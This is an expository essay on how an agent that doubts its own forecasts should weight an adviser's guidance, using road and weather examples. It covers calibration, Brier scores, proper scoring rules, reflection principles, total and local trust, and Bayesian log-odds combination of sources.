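# How an agent should weight other agents' guidance when its own predictions are unreliable

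## The question and the terms needed to state it

An agent that has to act on a prediction can use its own or rely on what other agents say, recommend or do. The choice matters most when the agent has reason to distrust its own predictions. Researchers in decision theory (the study of how to choose), epistemology (the study of what to believe) and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners) use different formal models to study how much weight the agent should give other agents' guidance in that case.

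A simple example illustrates the problem. A northern road and a southern road lead to a town. Exactly one is open today, and there is no prior reason to favour either. The agent's forecasts of which road is open are right 55% of the time, and those of a second agent, the adviser, are right 80% of the time. Today the agent forecasts that the southern road is open, and the adviser forecasts that the northern one is.

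Given these two percentages, it seems clear that the agent should go north, but a real agent rarely has such figures. The example also assumes that the adviser wants the agent to arrive, and it doesn't specify whether the adviser worked out the forecast or copied it from someone else.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A *credence* is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. Before either forecast comes in, the agent's credence that the north road is open is 0.5. Expected utility theorists often read probability as the agent's own degree of confidence, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics doesn't require this reading. One could instead use objective chances or the degree of confidence that the evidence warrants.

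*Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. Let arriving count as 1 and meeting a closed road as 0. The *expected utility* of an act A is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Always following its own forecast gives the agent 0.55, always following the adviser gives 0.80, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. These are averages over all days. On a day when the two forecasts differ, exactly one of them is right. The adviser's is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how often both are wrong on the same day.

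The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain decides whether to carry an umbrella. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the same order, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. With the first set of utilities, the umbrella is worth taking exactly when the credence in rain is above 0.5. A forecast that raises the agent's credence from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore doesn't change its choice, but one that lowers it to 0.4 does. So the value of guidance depends on the decision, and an accurate adviser can be useless for a particular choice.

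### Ways of being unreliable

How often a forecaster is right is a crude measure of skill because it ignores how sure the forecaster claimed to be. *Calibration* takes that into account. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for every probability he uses, the events he gives that probability happen that often in the long run. For example, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gave a 30% probability of rain.

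The *Brier score* measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose four forecasters each cover twenty days on the two roads. The adviser gives 80% to whichever road it favours, and that road is open on sixteen of the days. The gap is 0.2 on those sixteen days and 0.8 on the other four, so the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.64, and their average over the twenty days is 0.16. The table compares this score with those of two versions of the agent, one modest and one overconfident, and a forecaster who always gives each road 50%.

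| Forecaster | Probability given to the favoured road | Days on which that road was open | Brier score | Part due to bad calibration | Part due to lack of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 80% | 16 of 20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Agent, modest | 55% | 11 of 20 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Agent, overconfident | 90% | 11 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 |
| Always 50% | 50% (either road) | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

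The last two columns add up to the score. The part due to bad calibration is the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency $f$, and the remainder is $f(1-f)$.

The overconfident agent is *badly calibrated*, and its score is worse than that of someone who says 50% every day. An observer who has the agent's record, at least, can correct for this fairly easily. Dawid mentions the common suggestion of adjusting a poorly calibrated forecaster's figures before using them. If it rains only 20% of the time when he says "30%", one reads his "30%" as 20%. Reading the agent's "90%" as 55% lowers its score to that of the modest version.

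Relabelling doesn't help a forecaster who always says 50%, who is *calibrated but uninformative*. Dawid notes the same of a weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the concentration of the stated probabilities "sharpness", which such forecasts often lack. On their account, a good forecaster is as sharp as calibration permits. The modest agent is hardly better off than the constant forecaster, because it still knows little even though it recognizes this.

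The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, calculated it for ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double those on the table's scale.) He worried that forecasters learn to play the scoring system by reporting something other than what they think will happen. A *proper scoring rule* removes that incentive. Gneiting and Raftery define it as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and they call it strictly proper if no other report does as well.

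The Brier score passes this test, and the proof takes one line. If the agent's credence is $q$ and it reports $p$, the penalty it expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Without the squares the expected penalty would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, and anyone with a credence above one half would do best to report certainty. Under his own rule, Brier wrote, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the 1970s turned such rules into a systematic method for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

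An agent can also *lack the right hypotheses*, which is worse than the other two conditions because neither more data nor relabelling cures it. Dawid gives an example that carries over to the roads. Suppose the agent treats each day as a toss of the same coin, with an unknown bias, and starts out regarding every bias as equally likely. After $n$ days on which the north road was open $r$ times, its forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. But suppose that whichever road is open today will in fact be open tomorrow with probability 0.9. Over a long run each road is open half the time, so the agent's forecast settles near 50% and its forecasts look perfectly calibrated. The failure shows only if one picks out the days that follow an open north road, on which north is open 90% of the time against a forecast of 50%. A forecaster who gave yesterday's open road a 90% chance of being open today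 would score 0.09, while the agent scores 0.25. The agent also knows which road was open yesterday, but none of its hypotheses allows today's road to depend on yesterday's.

### What an adviser can supply

Guidance comes in several forms, and they differ in what they leave hidden.

A *reported probability* ("80% that north is open") is the most convenient form of guidance, since the agent can put it straight into its expected utility calculation. But the agent can't see the evidence behind the figure, or whether the figure matches what the adviser believes. An 80% from someone who has just driven past the junction looks the same as an 80% from someone who has read the same bulletin as the agent.

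A *recommended action* ("go north") combines the adviser's credence with some set of utilities. An adviser might give the same recommendation with a credence of 0.51 or 0.99. The credence could even be below one half, if the adviser would profit from the trip north or thinks a wasted trip north is less bad than a wasted trip south. If the agent's stakes differ from those the adviser had in mind, the recommendation may be wrong for the agent even when the forecast behind it is excellent.

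With an *observed choice*, the agent sees another driver turn north, but nobody has addressed the agent. If the driver does not know that anyone is watching, this rules out some kinds of deceit. But the driver may be going somewhere else or following the car in front.

A *correction* is the form of guidance that contains the least information. It identifies a fault in the agent's reasoning but usually leaves out the right answer, so the agent still has to make its own prediction. The forum post *Whose reasoning can you rely on when your own is faulty?* gives the example of someone who knows the domain, but need not be a friend or generally trustworthy, saying "Your math is wrong". The post recommends rechecking the work or asking for clarification. The advantage of a correction is that the agent can often verify it.

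To decide how much weight to give guidance, an agent may need information beyond the guidance itself. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys research on what additional information a human supervisor needs when receiving a prediction or recommendation from an artificial agent, and sorts that information into a taxonomy.

An agent's *revealed preference* is what its choices show about what it wants, given what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest formal version, which leaves belief aside: X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Theories of this kind require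 choices to be consistent. If someone chooses X when Y is available, they should not choose Y and reject X from any other set that contains both.

People break the consistency rule for good reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but on the next visit goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine, presumably having learned something about the host. Critics of Samuelson's programme argue that choices depend on what people believe their choices will bring about, and most economists have not followed him in dropping mental states altogether. The road example shows why the definition has to include belief. A driver who turns north probably does so because she wants to reach the town and thinks that road is open, rather than because she likes going north. An onlooker who wants to learn from her turn has to separate what she believes from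 what she wants, but many combinations of the two could explain the same turn.

### Two quantities to compare

The agent has to compare its confidence in its own prediction with its confidence in the adviser's predictive value. In the road case, these are 55% and 80%.

An agent's confidence in its own prediction is distinct from the probability stated in that prediction, though the two are easily confused. The overconfident agent in the table states 90%, but its forecasts deserve only 55% confidence. Even an ideally consistent reasoner has trouble representing this difference. Dawid proves that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who forecasts day by day while seeing the results, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run. He regards this as a paradox for the theory because no realistic forecaster would be so certain. If he is right, the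 agent's doubt about its own forecasts must come from outside the probability model that generates them, for instance from a record of past results that the agent is willing to treat as evidence against the model.

The adviser's predictive value is how much the guidance improves the agent's prediction, so it depends on the agent too. An adviser who is right 80% of the time by reading a bulletin adds nothing for an agent who has already read and understood it. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a decision maker who knows little about an event and asks an expert for a probability. It suggests that notions such as the expert's calibration "cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker". When the guidance is a recommendation, the adviser's accuracy is not the only thing that matters. The grounds for trust in *Whose reasoning can you rely on when your own is faulty?*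 include whether the adviser's goals align with one's own and whether the adviser has an accurate picture of one's options.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) distinguishes two senses of trust, an agent's readiness to believe what another says and its readiness to let another act on its behalf. The agent can raise its credence in the north road and keep driving, or it can let the other agent drive. *Deference* is letting another's opinion or choice replace one's own, wholly or on some questions. The note *Epistemic deference* distinguishes this from averaging the views of everyone nearby, because someone who defers can pick a single person and ignore the rest.

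Poor forecasts alone don't give an agent reason to defer, because the adviser may be worse. If the agent is right 55% of the time and the adviser 52%, the agent does better on its own. At 50%, the adviser's forecasts are worthless. At 20%, they are as valuable as at 80%, provided that the agent knows the figure and drives the opposite way. Self-doubt by itself supports only a retreat to the base rate, which Brier recommends for a forecaster with no skill. In the road example, that means a credence of one half and no reason to prefer either direction. The agent needs evidence about the adviser to move from there towards the adviser's answer, and an agent with poor judgement about roads may also have poor judgement about advisers.

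The main answers differ in how they get and use that evidence. One is to hand the decision to whichever predictor the agent expects to be more accurate, under a condition called total trust. Total trust means that when the agent learns that the adviser's estimate is at least some value, its own estimate becomes at least that value too. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) connects this condition with expected accuracy. The Bayesian answer treats guidance as one more piece of evidence and combines it with what the agent already believes. Other answers give more weight to advisers who have predicted well in the past. When advisers act but do not report, the agent can infer what they believe and want from their choices. Where a mistake cannot be undone, the agent can ask a mentor, an adviser who can say what to do and is assumed to act safely. Another proposal, for advisers whom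 the agent cannot model at all, relies on Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that the agent cannot express as probabilities over possibilities it can describe.

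## Handing the decision to the better predictor

An agent that expects an adviser to predict better than it does can let the adviser decide, as long as the adviser uses its own probabilities and the agent's utilities. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent defers to an adviser if it would be at least as willing to let the adviser decide this way as to decide for itself, whatever the decision. They propose this in place of older rules that have the agent copy the adviser's probabilities.

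Both approaches use the same model. It has a finite set of *worlds*, each of which specifies everything relevant to the decision and what the adviser believes. The agent knows its own credences, $\pi$. In world $w$, the adviser's credences are $P_w$. Because the agent doesn't know which world is actual, it usually doesn't know the adviser's credences. $P$ without a subscript stands for the adviser's actual credences, whatever they are.

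### Why copying the adviser's credences fails

*Reflection* is the simplest copying rule. On learning that the adviser's credences are $\rho$, the agent adopts $\rho$:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P=\rho)=\rho$$

Reflection, the rule that an agent should adopt its adviser's credence, breaks down when the adviser is unsure of its own expertise. This can easily happen when the agent defers to whoever fits a description, such as "whoever has read the evidence best", because that person may not know that they fit it. Dorst gives a small example in *Evidence*. The better judge is either Imani, who is certain that she is the better judge, or the agent, which gives each of them a 50% chance. Suppose the agent learns that the better judge, whoever that is, gives 50% to the claim that Imani is the better judge. Reflection tells the agent to adopt 50%. But Imani gives that claim 100%, so she can't be the better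 judge, and the agent's credence in the claim should be zero.

The same thing happens with any adviser that gives some probability to not being the right one to consult. Suppose $\rho$ gives the claim that $P=\rho$ a probability of only 0.7. An agent that learns $P=\rho$ becomes certain of it, but reflection also requires the agent to be 70% sure of it. So reflection conflicts with the laws of probability unless the agent is sure that its adviser has no such doubts, and requiring that would rule out many good advisers.

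*New Reflection* is the most popular repair:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P=\rho)=\rho(\cdot \mid P=\rho)$$

Here the agent adopts the credences the adviser would have if it learned that it was the adviser. This gives the right answer about Imani. It also has a good rationale, since the agent has just learned something the adviser didn't know and should respond to it as the adviser would.

The trouble is that New Reflection is too weak. Let the two worlds be "north road open" and "south road open", let the agent give each 0.5, and let the adviser's credences be

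$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the adviser's probabilities for north and south if the north road is open, and the second row gives them if the south road is open. Whichever road is open, the adviser favours the other one. New Reflection still holds. If the agent learns that the adviser has the credences in the first row, it becomes certain that north is open, because the adviser has those credences only in that world. Conditioning the first row on the same fact also gives north a probability of 1. The same reasoning applies to the second row.

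But suppose a bet pays 1 for naming the open road and costs 1 for naming the closed one. If north is open, the adviser expects 0.6 from betting on south and −0.6 from betting on north, so it bets on south and loses. If south is open, it bets on north and loses again. Handing over the bet is worth −1 to the agent, while betting on either road itself is worth 0. The agent shouldn't let this adviser place the bet, but it can benefit from doing the opposite of what the adviser suggests, as it can with the forecaster who is right only 20% of the time.

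### Value and total trust

Dorst and colleagues turn the preference for handing over into a condition, which they call *Value*. An option $O$ is anything that pays some amount of utility in each world, and a decision is a finite set of options. Let $S$ be the policy of taking whichever option the adviser's credences recommend in the actual world. The agent values the adviser if, for every decision and every option $O$ in it,

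$$E_\pi(S)\ \ge\ E_\pi(O)$$

An agent that switches to an adviser's credences when this condition fails can lose money whatever happens. In the case above, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet that pays 1.5 if north is open and costs 0.5 if south is. The agent accepts because it expects to gain 0.5. The bookmaker then offers a second bet, which costs 2 if north is open and pays 2 if south is, and the adviser decides whether to take it. If north is open, the adviser accepts, and the agent loses 2 after winning 1.5, a net loss of 0.5. If south is open, the adviser declines, and the agent still has its loss of 0.5 from the first bet. Dorst and colleagues prove that a pair of bets like this exists exactly when Value fails.

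Value is hard to check directly because it covers every possible decision. A condition on credences would be easier to check, and Dorst had nearly found one. He noticed that learning the adviser's exact credence in a claim can count against the claim, because it may show that the credence is lower than the agent expected, as happened with Imani. Learning that the credence is *at least* some value can only suggest that it is higher than expected, which is never evidence against the claim if the adviser's credences are at all positively correlated with the truth. So he proposed that an agent who learns that the adviser is at least $t$ confident of a claim should be at least $t$ confident too. He also required the same for conditional credences, and conjectured that the two requirements together were equivalent to Value.

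A computer search found a counterexample with three worlds. The table shows the agent's credence in each world, and the adviser's credence in each world depending on which world is actual.

| World | Agent | Adviser, if the first is actual | Adviser, if the second is actual | Adviser, if the third is actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
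| Third | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The agent meets Dorst's condition for every claim. A gamble pays 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The adviser estimates its value at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world, so it always accepts. The agent expects the gamble to lose 0.26, so it would rather decline than let the adviser choose. The agent trusts the adviser about each claim but disagrees about the gamble's value, which depends on several claims.

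*Total trust* closes this gap by covering quantities as well as claims. Where $E(X)$ is the adviser's estimate of a quantity $X$, the agent totally trusts the adviser if, for every $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X)\ge t]\ \ge\ t$$

Applying the condition to $-X$ shows that when the agent learns that the adviser's estimate is at most $t$, its own estimate is at most $t$ too. Total trust fails in the counterexample at $t=0.3$. The agent already knows that the adviser's estimate is at least 0.3, so learning this leaves its own estimate at −0.26.

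Total trust is equivalent to Value. To see that Value implies total trust, suppose total trust fails, so that on learning that the adviser's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, the agent would estimate $X$ at some $a$ below $t$. Suppose also that the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment just below $t$, set higher than $a$ and higher than any estimate below $t$ that the adviser might have. The adviser then picks $X$ exactly when its estimate is at least $t$. In those cases the agent expects only $a$, which is less than the payment, and in all other cases it gets the payment. The agent therefore expects to do better by taking the payment every time than by letting the adviser choose, so Value fails.

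For the other half, suppose the agent totally trusts the adviser but expects some option $O$ to do better than the policy $S$. Then in at least one world the adviser must also expect $O$ to do better than $S$. Otherwise its estimate of $O-S$ would be at most zero in every world, and total trust would bring the agent's estimate down to zero or below. Now find the world and the option for which the adviser's expected advantage over $S$ is largest. Call that option $O^*$ and the advantage $M$, which is above zero. Wherever the adviser puts the advantage of $O^*$ at $M$ or more, $O^*$ must be the option it picks, since its actual pick would otherwise have an even larger advantage. But wherever the adviser picks $O^*$, the policy and $O^*$ pay exactly the same. So on learning that the adviser's estimate of $O^*-S$ is at least $M$, the agent's own estimate is 0, which contradicts total trust. (This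 ignores ties between options, which the full proof deals with.)

### Why trust goes with expected accuracy

An agent may prefer an adviser's decisions because it expects the adviser to be more accurate. It can expect this even when accuracy is measured by a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the agent expects its own credence to score better than any other number it could name, but it can't name the adviser's credence, which depends on what the world is like and may be higher when the claim is true.

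Levinstein proved in 2019 that for a single claim, trust in Dorst's threshold sense is equivalent to expecting the adviser to be at least as accurate on every proper score. Campbell-Moore then described the proper scores for estimates of quantities, and Dorst and colleagues used her result to extend the equivalence to total trust. The key fact is that every such score adds up losses from simple choices. If the estimate is $e$ and the quantity turns out to be $x$, the penalty has the form

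$$\int_{\min(e,x)}^{\max(e,x)} |t-x|\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $f$ is a weight that differs from one score to another. Each $t$ corresponds to a choice between the quantity and a fixed payment of $t$. Someone whose estimate is on the wrong side of $t$ makes the wrong choice and loses $|t-x|$. Equal weight on all thresholds gives half the squared gap, which is the Brier score up to a constant.

The equivalence follows. An agent that totally trusts the adviser about $X$ expects the adviser to do at least as well as itself in each of these choices, and therefore on any weighted sum of them. If trust fails at some thresholds, the agent expects to be more accurate than the adviser under a score that puts nearly all its weight on those thresholds. In the three-world counterexample, under a score that puts most of its weight on whether the gamble is worth more or less than zero, the agent's expected penalty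 is 1.082 and the adviser's is 1.107.

The condition must cover every proper score, because a better expected Brier score isn't enough. In another three-world example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent's credences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The adviser gives the first world 0.9 if the first or second world is actual, and 0.4 if the third is. On the claim that the first world is actual, the agent expects a Brier score of 0.165 from the adviser and 0.24 from itself, and it expects the adviser to do better on every other claim too. But on learning that the adviser is at least 90% sure of the first world, the agent becomes only 80% sure. If a bet on that world costs 0.85 and pays 1, the adviser will buy it when 90% sure, but the agent, knowing the adviser's credence, would want it to decline.

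Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, the equivalence fails, and expecting more accuracy no longer explains why the agent would hand over its decisions. Dorst and colleagues take this as some reason to allow many measures. They don't settle whether agents may choose a measure freely, whether one measure is right but agents can be unsure which, or whether it is indeterminate which one is right. I think the mathematics allows a simpler reading. An agent that doesn't know which bets it will face doesn't know how to weight the thresholds, so it needs total trust to be safe on any weighting.

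### A worked example

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study when people should delegate to AI systems, and they illustrate total trust with a two-world adviser that is better than the one above:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

In the road example, this adviser gives north an 80% chance of being open when it is open, and a 10% chance when south is open. The agent again gives each road a 50% chance. A bet wins 1 if the chosen road is open and loses 1 if it is closed. When north is open, the adviser expects 0.6 from north and −0.6 from south, so it picks north. When south is open, it expects −0.8 from north and 0.8 from south, so it picks south. Because the adviser wins the bet in both cases, delegating is worth 1 to the agent, compared with 0 for deciding alone.

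Reflection fails because the agent becomes certain of north when it learns that the adviser gives north 80%. Total trust still holds. The adviser's credence in north can only be 0.8 or 0.1. If the agent learns that this credence is at least 0.8, its own rises to 1. If the agent learns only that the adviser's credence is at least 0.1, it gains no information and stays at 0.5, which is still above 0.1. The same check works for south, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2. With only two worlds, any other quantity is a rescaled bet on one of the roads, so these checks are enough. The agent also expects the adviser to be more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.025 compared with 0.25 for itself.

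The table shows what Value guarantees as the stakes vary. It gives the agent's expected gain from having the option to buy a bet that pays 1 if north is open.

| Price of the bet | Agent decides alone | Adviser decides | Agent decides after hearing the adviser's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

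The adviser never does worse than the agent alone, and it does better at moderate prices. At a price of 0.90, the adviser declines even when north is open because it is only 80% sure, although an agent that had heard the "80%" would buy.

Dorst and colleagues also give conditions for an adviser to deserve total trust. In each world, the adviser's credences must be a weighted average of what it would think if told that it was the adviser and what it might have thought in the other worlds it considers possible. The agent's credences must in turn be a weighted average of the adviser's possible credences. Both rows here meet the first condition. The first row, for example, is 7/9 of certainty in north plus 2/9 of the second row. The adviser in the earlier matrix fails because it gives north 0.2 when north is open, and no weighted average of 1 and 0.8 equals 0.2.

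### Trusting an adviser on some questions only

Few advisers deserve trust on everything, so Dorst and colleagues define a local version of total trust, which applies only to quantities that depend on the answer to a given question, such as whether it will rain. The local version must include both the "at least" and the "at most" forms of the condition, because the second no longer follows from the first.

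The forum post *Local Trust* explains the idea with Alice, a forecaster who only gives one of four probabilities for rain. The agent believes the following about her.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | never |

Before hearing from her, the agent's credence in rain is 40%. If it learns that she is at least 75% sure, this becomes

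$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{15}+0.7\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac1{15}+\tfrac13}=\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.75,$$

which just meets the threshold. If it learns that she is exactly 75% sure, it moves to 70%, because the days on which she is certain no longer pull the figure up. So the agent trusts Alice about rain without reflecting her. This has nothing to do with self-doubt on her part, and Alice may be certain of her own expertise. When trust covers every question, by contrast, an adviser without self-doubt deserves total trust only if the agent also reflects it.

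The agent can thus prefer Alice's credences to its original ones and still improve on hers. Suppose a bet on rain costs 0.72 and pays 1. On its own, the agent declines and gains nothing. Alice would buy whether her forecast was 75% or 100%, for an expected gain of 0.012. If the agent hears her forecast before deciding, it buys only at 100%, for an expected gain of about 0.019. Expected Brier scores improve in the same order, from 0.24 for the agent's prior credence to 0.1458 for Alice's credence and 0.1450 for the agent's updated credence. The agent's improvement on Alice is tiny, so in practice it might reasonably adopt her credence unchanged. Under reflection it could not improve on her, because its updated credence would equal hers.

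Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* uses "local" differently, to mean matching the adviser's credence in one proposition at a time rather than all its credences at once. Gallow proves that these two kinds of matching differ only for a peculiar adviser whose possible credences form a closed cycle. Alice satisfies neither of these forms of reflection.

*Belief Revision and Trust* limits an adviser's authority differently, and represents beliefs without probabilities. The agent sorts the possible states into groups, and trusts the adviser to tell one group from another but not to tell apart the states within a group. Before revising its beliefs, the agent widens each report to include every state that the adviser isn't trusted to distinguish from those reported. Suppose it trusts the adviser about roads but not about weather, and the adviser reports that the north road is open and the day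 will be dry. The agent revises its beliefs only with "the north road is open". If the adviser instead reports that the north road is open exactly when the day is dry, the agent learns nothing, because the widened report covers every state.

This filter suits reports that mix subjects, and it doesn't require the agent to have credences about what the adviser believes. But the agent accepts whatever passes the filter as is, so it can't treat Alice's 75% as 70%. To handle advisers who disagree, the model adds a distance between states, which represents how strongly the agent trusts a given adviser to tell them apart. The agent then follows the more trusted report. These distances rank advisers but don't measure how often each one is right.

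### Objections and replies

Total trust across all decisions is demanding, and a small change in the adviser's credences can destroy it. Suppose there are three worlds and the agent gives each 1/3. In two examples from Dorst and colleagues, the adviser always gives the actual world half of its credence and splits the rest between the other two. The agent totally trusts the adviser in the first example. The second example is the same, except that when the second world is actual, the adviser moves 1/16 of its credence from the third world to the first. Suppose a gamble pays 5 in the first world, loses 1 in the second, and loses 10 in the third. The second adviser accepts it only when the second world is actual, and so loses 1. The agent would decline the gamble in every world if it decided for itself, so deferring to this adviser leaves it worse off.

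Herrmann and colleagues concede that total trust rarely holds in practice, but argue that an agent seldom needs it. If the agent has some idea of which decisions are likely to come up, it can delegate whenever it expects the adviser to do better on them on average, even if it would rather decide some gambles itself. This seems right, but it gives up the guarantee that made total trust attractive, and the agent now also has to predict which decisions it will face. They then consider advisers with different values, where trusting the adviser's beliefs is not enough.

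The other way to ask for less is to restrict trust to one question, which Dorst and colleagues recommend for most real advisers. The link with accuracy still holds, but they only conjecture that local total trust guarantees a preference for the adviser's choices on that question. The guarantee does hold for a choice between two options. The adviser picks $A$ over $B$ when it estimates $A-B$ at zero or more, and by local trust the agent's own estimate is then at least zero too. With more options, the proof given earlier relies on the adviser's estimate of $O-S$, which depends on what the adviser will choose as well as on the weather, so trust about the weather doesn't cover it.

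The main results also assume finitely many worlds. The proof that total trust implies Value uses the largest expected advantage, which may not exist when there are infinitely many advantages. This seems a minor limitation for an adviser that reports whole percentages about a few outcomes. It matters more for estimates of continuous quantities such as rainfall or prices, unless the agent is willing to round them.

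The most serious limitation for an unreliable agent is that every expectation in Value, total trust and the accuracy comparison is the agent's own. Suppose the agent on the roads is right 55% of the time and believes that the adviser is right 80% of the time. It will prefer to hand over the decision even if the adviser is actually right only 45% of the time. A reader of *Local Trust* raised the related worry that the agent seems to know more about Alice's calibration than she does. The reply accepts this. Alice is an expert on rain and not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions, and the conditions for trust concern how the agent responds to her credences, whether or not she is calibrated.

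## Treating guidance as evidence and combining it with one's own view

An agent that hears Alice say "75%" and moves to 70% is treating her forecast as evidence about rain. The Bayesian approach treats all guidance this way. Morris (1974) presented what he considered the first theory of expert advice wholly consistent with the subjective view of probability, in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*. Valsecchi (2008) explains in *Learning from Experts* that consulting an expert, in Morris's theory, is like performing an experiment. The agent doesn't know beforehand what the expert will say, and it applies Bayes' theorem to the answer as it would to any other result.

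To do this, the agent has to judge how likely the adviser was to make this statement if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Valsecchi suggests imagining that an honest clairvoyant has announced the outcome, and then asking what the adviser would have said. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

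The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much weight the agent should give the statement. If the adviser would have said the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the agent's credence doesn't change.

Two advisers with the same overall success rate can have different ratios. Suppose one adviser says "north" on 80% of the days when the north road is open and on 20% of the days when the south road is open, so its "north" has a ratio of 4. Another says "north" on 95% and 35% of those days, respectively. If each road is open equally often, both advisers are right 80% of the time, but the second adviser's "north" has a ratio of only 2.7, while its "south" has a ratio of 13 in favour of south. The calculations below assume that neither the agent's reliability nor the adviser's depends on which road is open.

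### Log-odds weights

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A source that is right with probability $p$ then has a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 0.20 for the agent at 55% and 1.39 for the adviser at 80%. The agent may add these weights only if the errors are independent, meaning that the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on days when the agent is wrong.

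Today the adviser favours north and the agent favours south. The total for north is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19, which gives odds of about 3.3 and a credence of 77%. If both had favoured north, the total would have been 1.59 and the credence 83%.

The agent's own forecast therefore changes its credence but never its choice of road, because 0.20 is smaller than 1.39. The forecast can still affect other decisions, such as whether to buy a ticket that costs 0.80 and pays 1 if the adviser's road is open. The ticket is worth buying at 83% but not at 77%. However, combining the two forecasts improves accuracy only slightly, with an expected Brier score of 0.159 compared with 0.160 for the adviser alone.

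Several weak sources can together outweigh a stronger one. If the agent and six other independent sources, each as weak as the agent, all favour south, their total weight is 1.405. This slightly exceeds the adviser's 1.386 and leaves a credence of 50.5% in south. But all seven oppose the adviser on only about 0.6% of days. A majority of the seven is right about 61% of the time, and it would take about seventy such sources for the majority to be right as often as the adviser.

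Sources that share information are worth less than this. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones. If all seven repeat the same bulletin, they count as one source. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) finds that the value of each additional source can fall quickly, and that even a very large number of sources may leave the agent far from certain.

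### Reading a stated probability

When an adviser states a probability, the agent still has to work out what the statement is evidence for. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) gives an example with a meteorologist and an onlooker, in which probabilities are expressed as log-odds. The onlooker expects the meteorologist's log-odds for rain to average 1 (a probability of 73%) before rainy days and −1 before dry days. The meteorologist's real opinion varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and what he states differs from his real opinion with a standard deviation of 0.5.

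The variance of his stated log-odds around each average is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. An onlooker who starts at 50% and applies Bayes' theorem multiplies the stated log-odds by the distance between the averages divided by this variance, or 2/1.25 = 1.6. A stated 67% becomes 75%, and a stated 82% becomes 92%. The onlooker ends up more confident than the meteorologist because, on the onlooker's assumptions, the meteorologist is too cautious.

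With a variance of 4, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the stated 82% would fall to 68%. The onlooker adopts the meteorologist's figure unchanged only if the variance is exactly 2. Reflection is therefore a special case of the Bayesian approach, and in this model it is correct only by coincidence.

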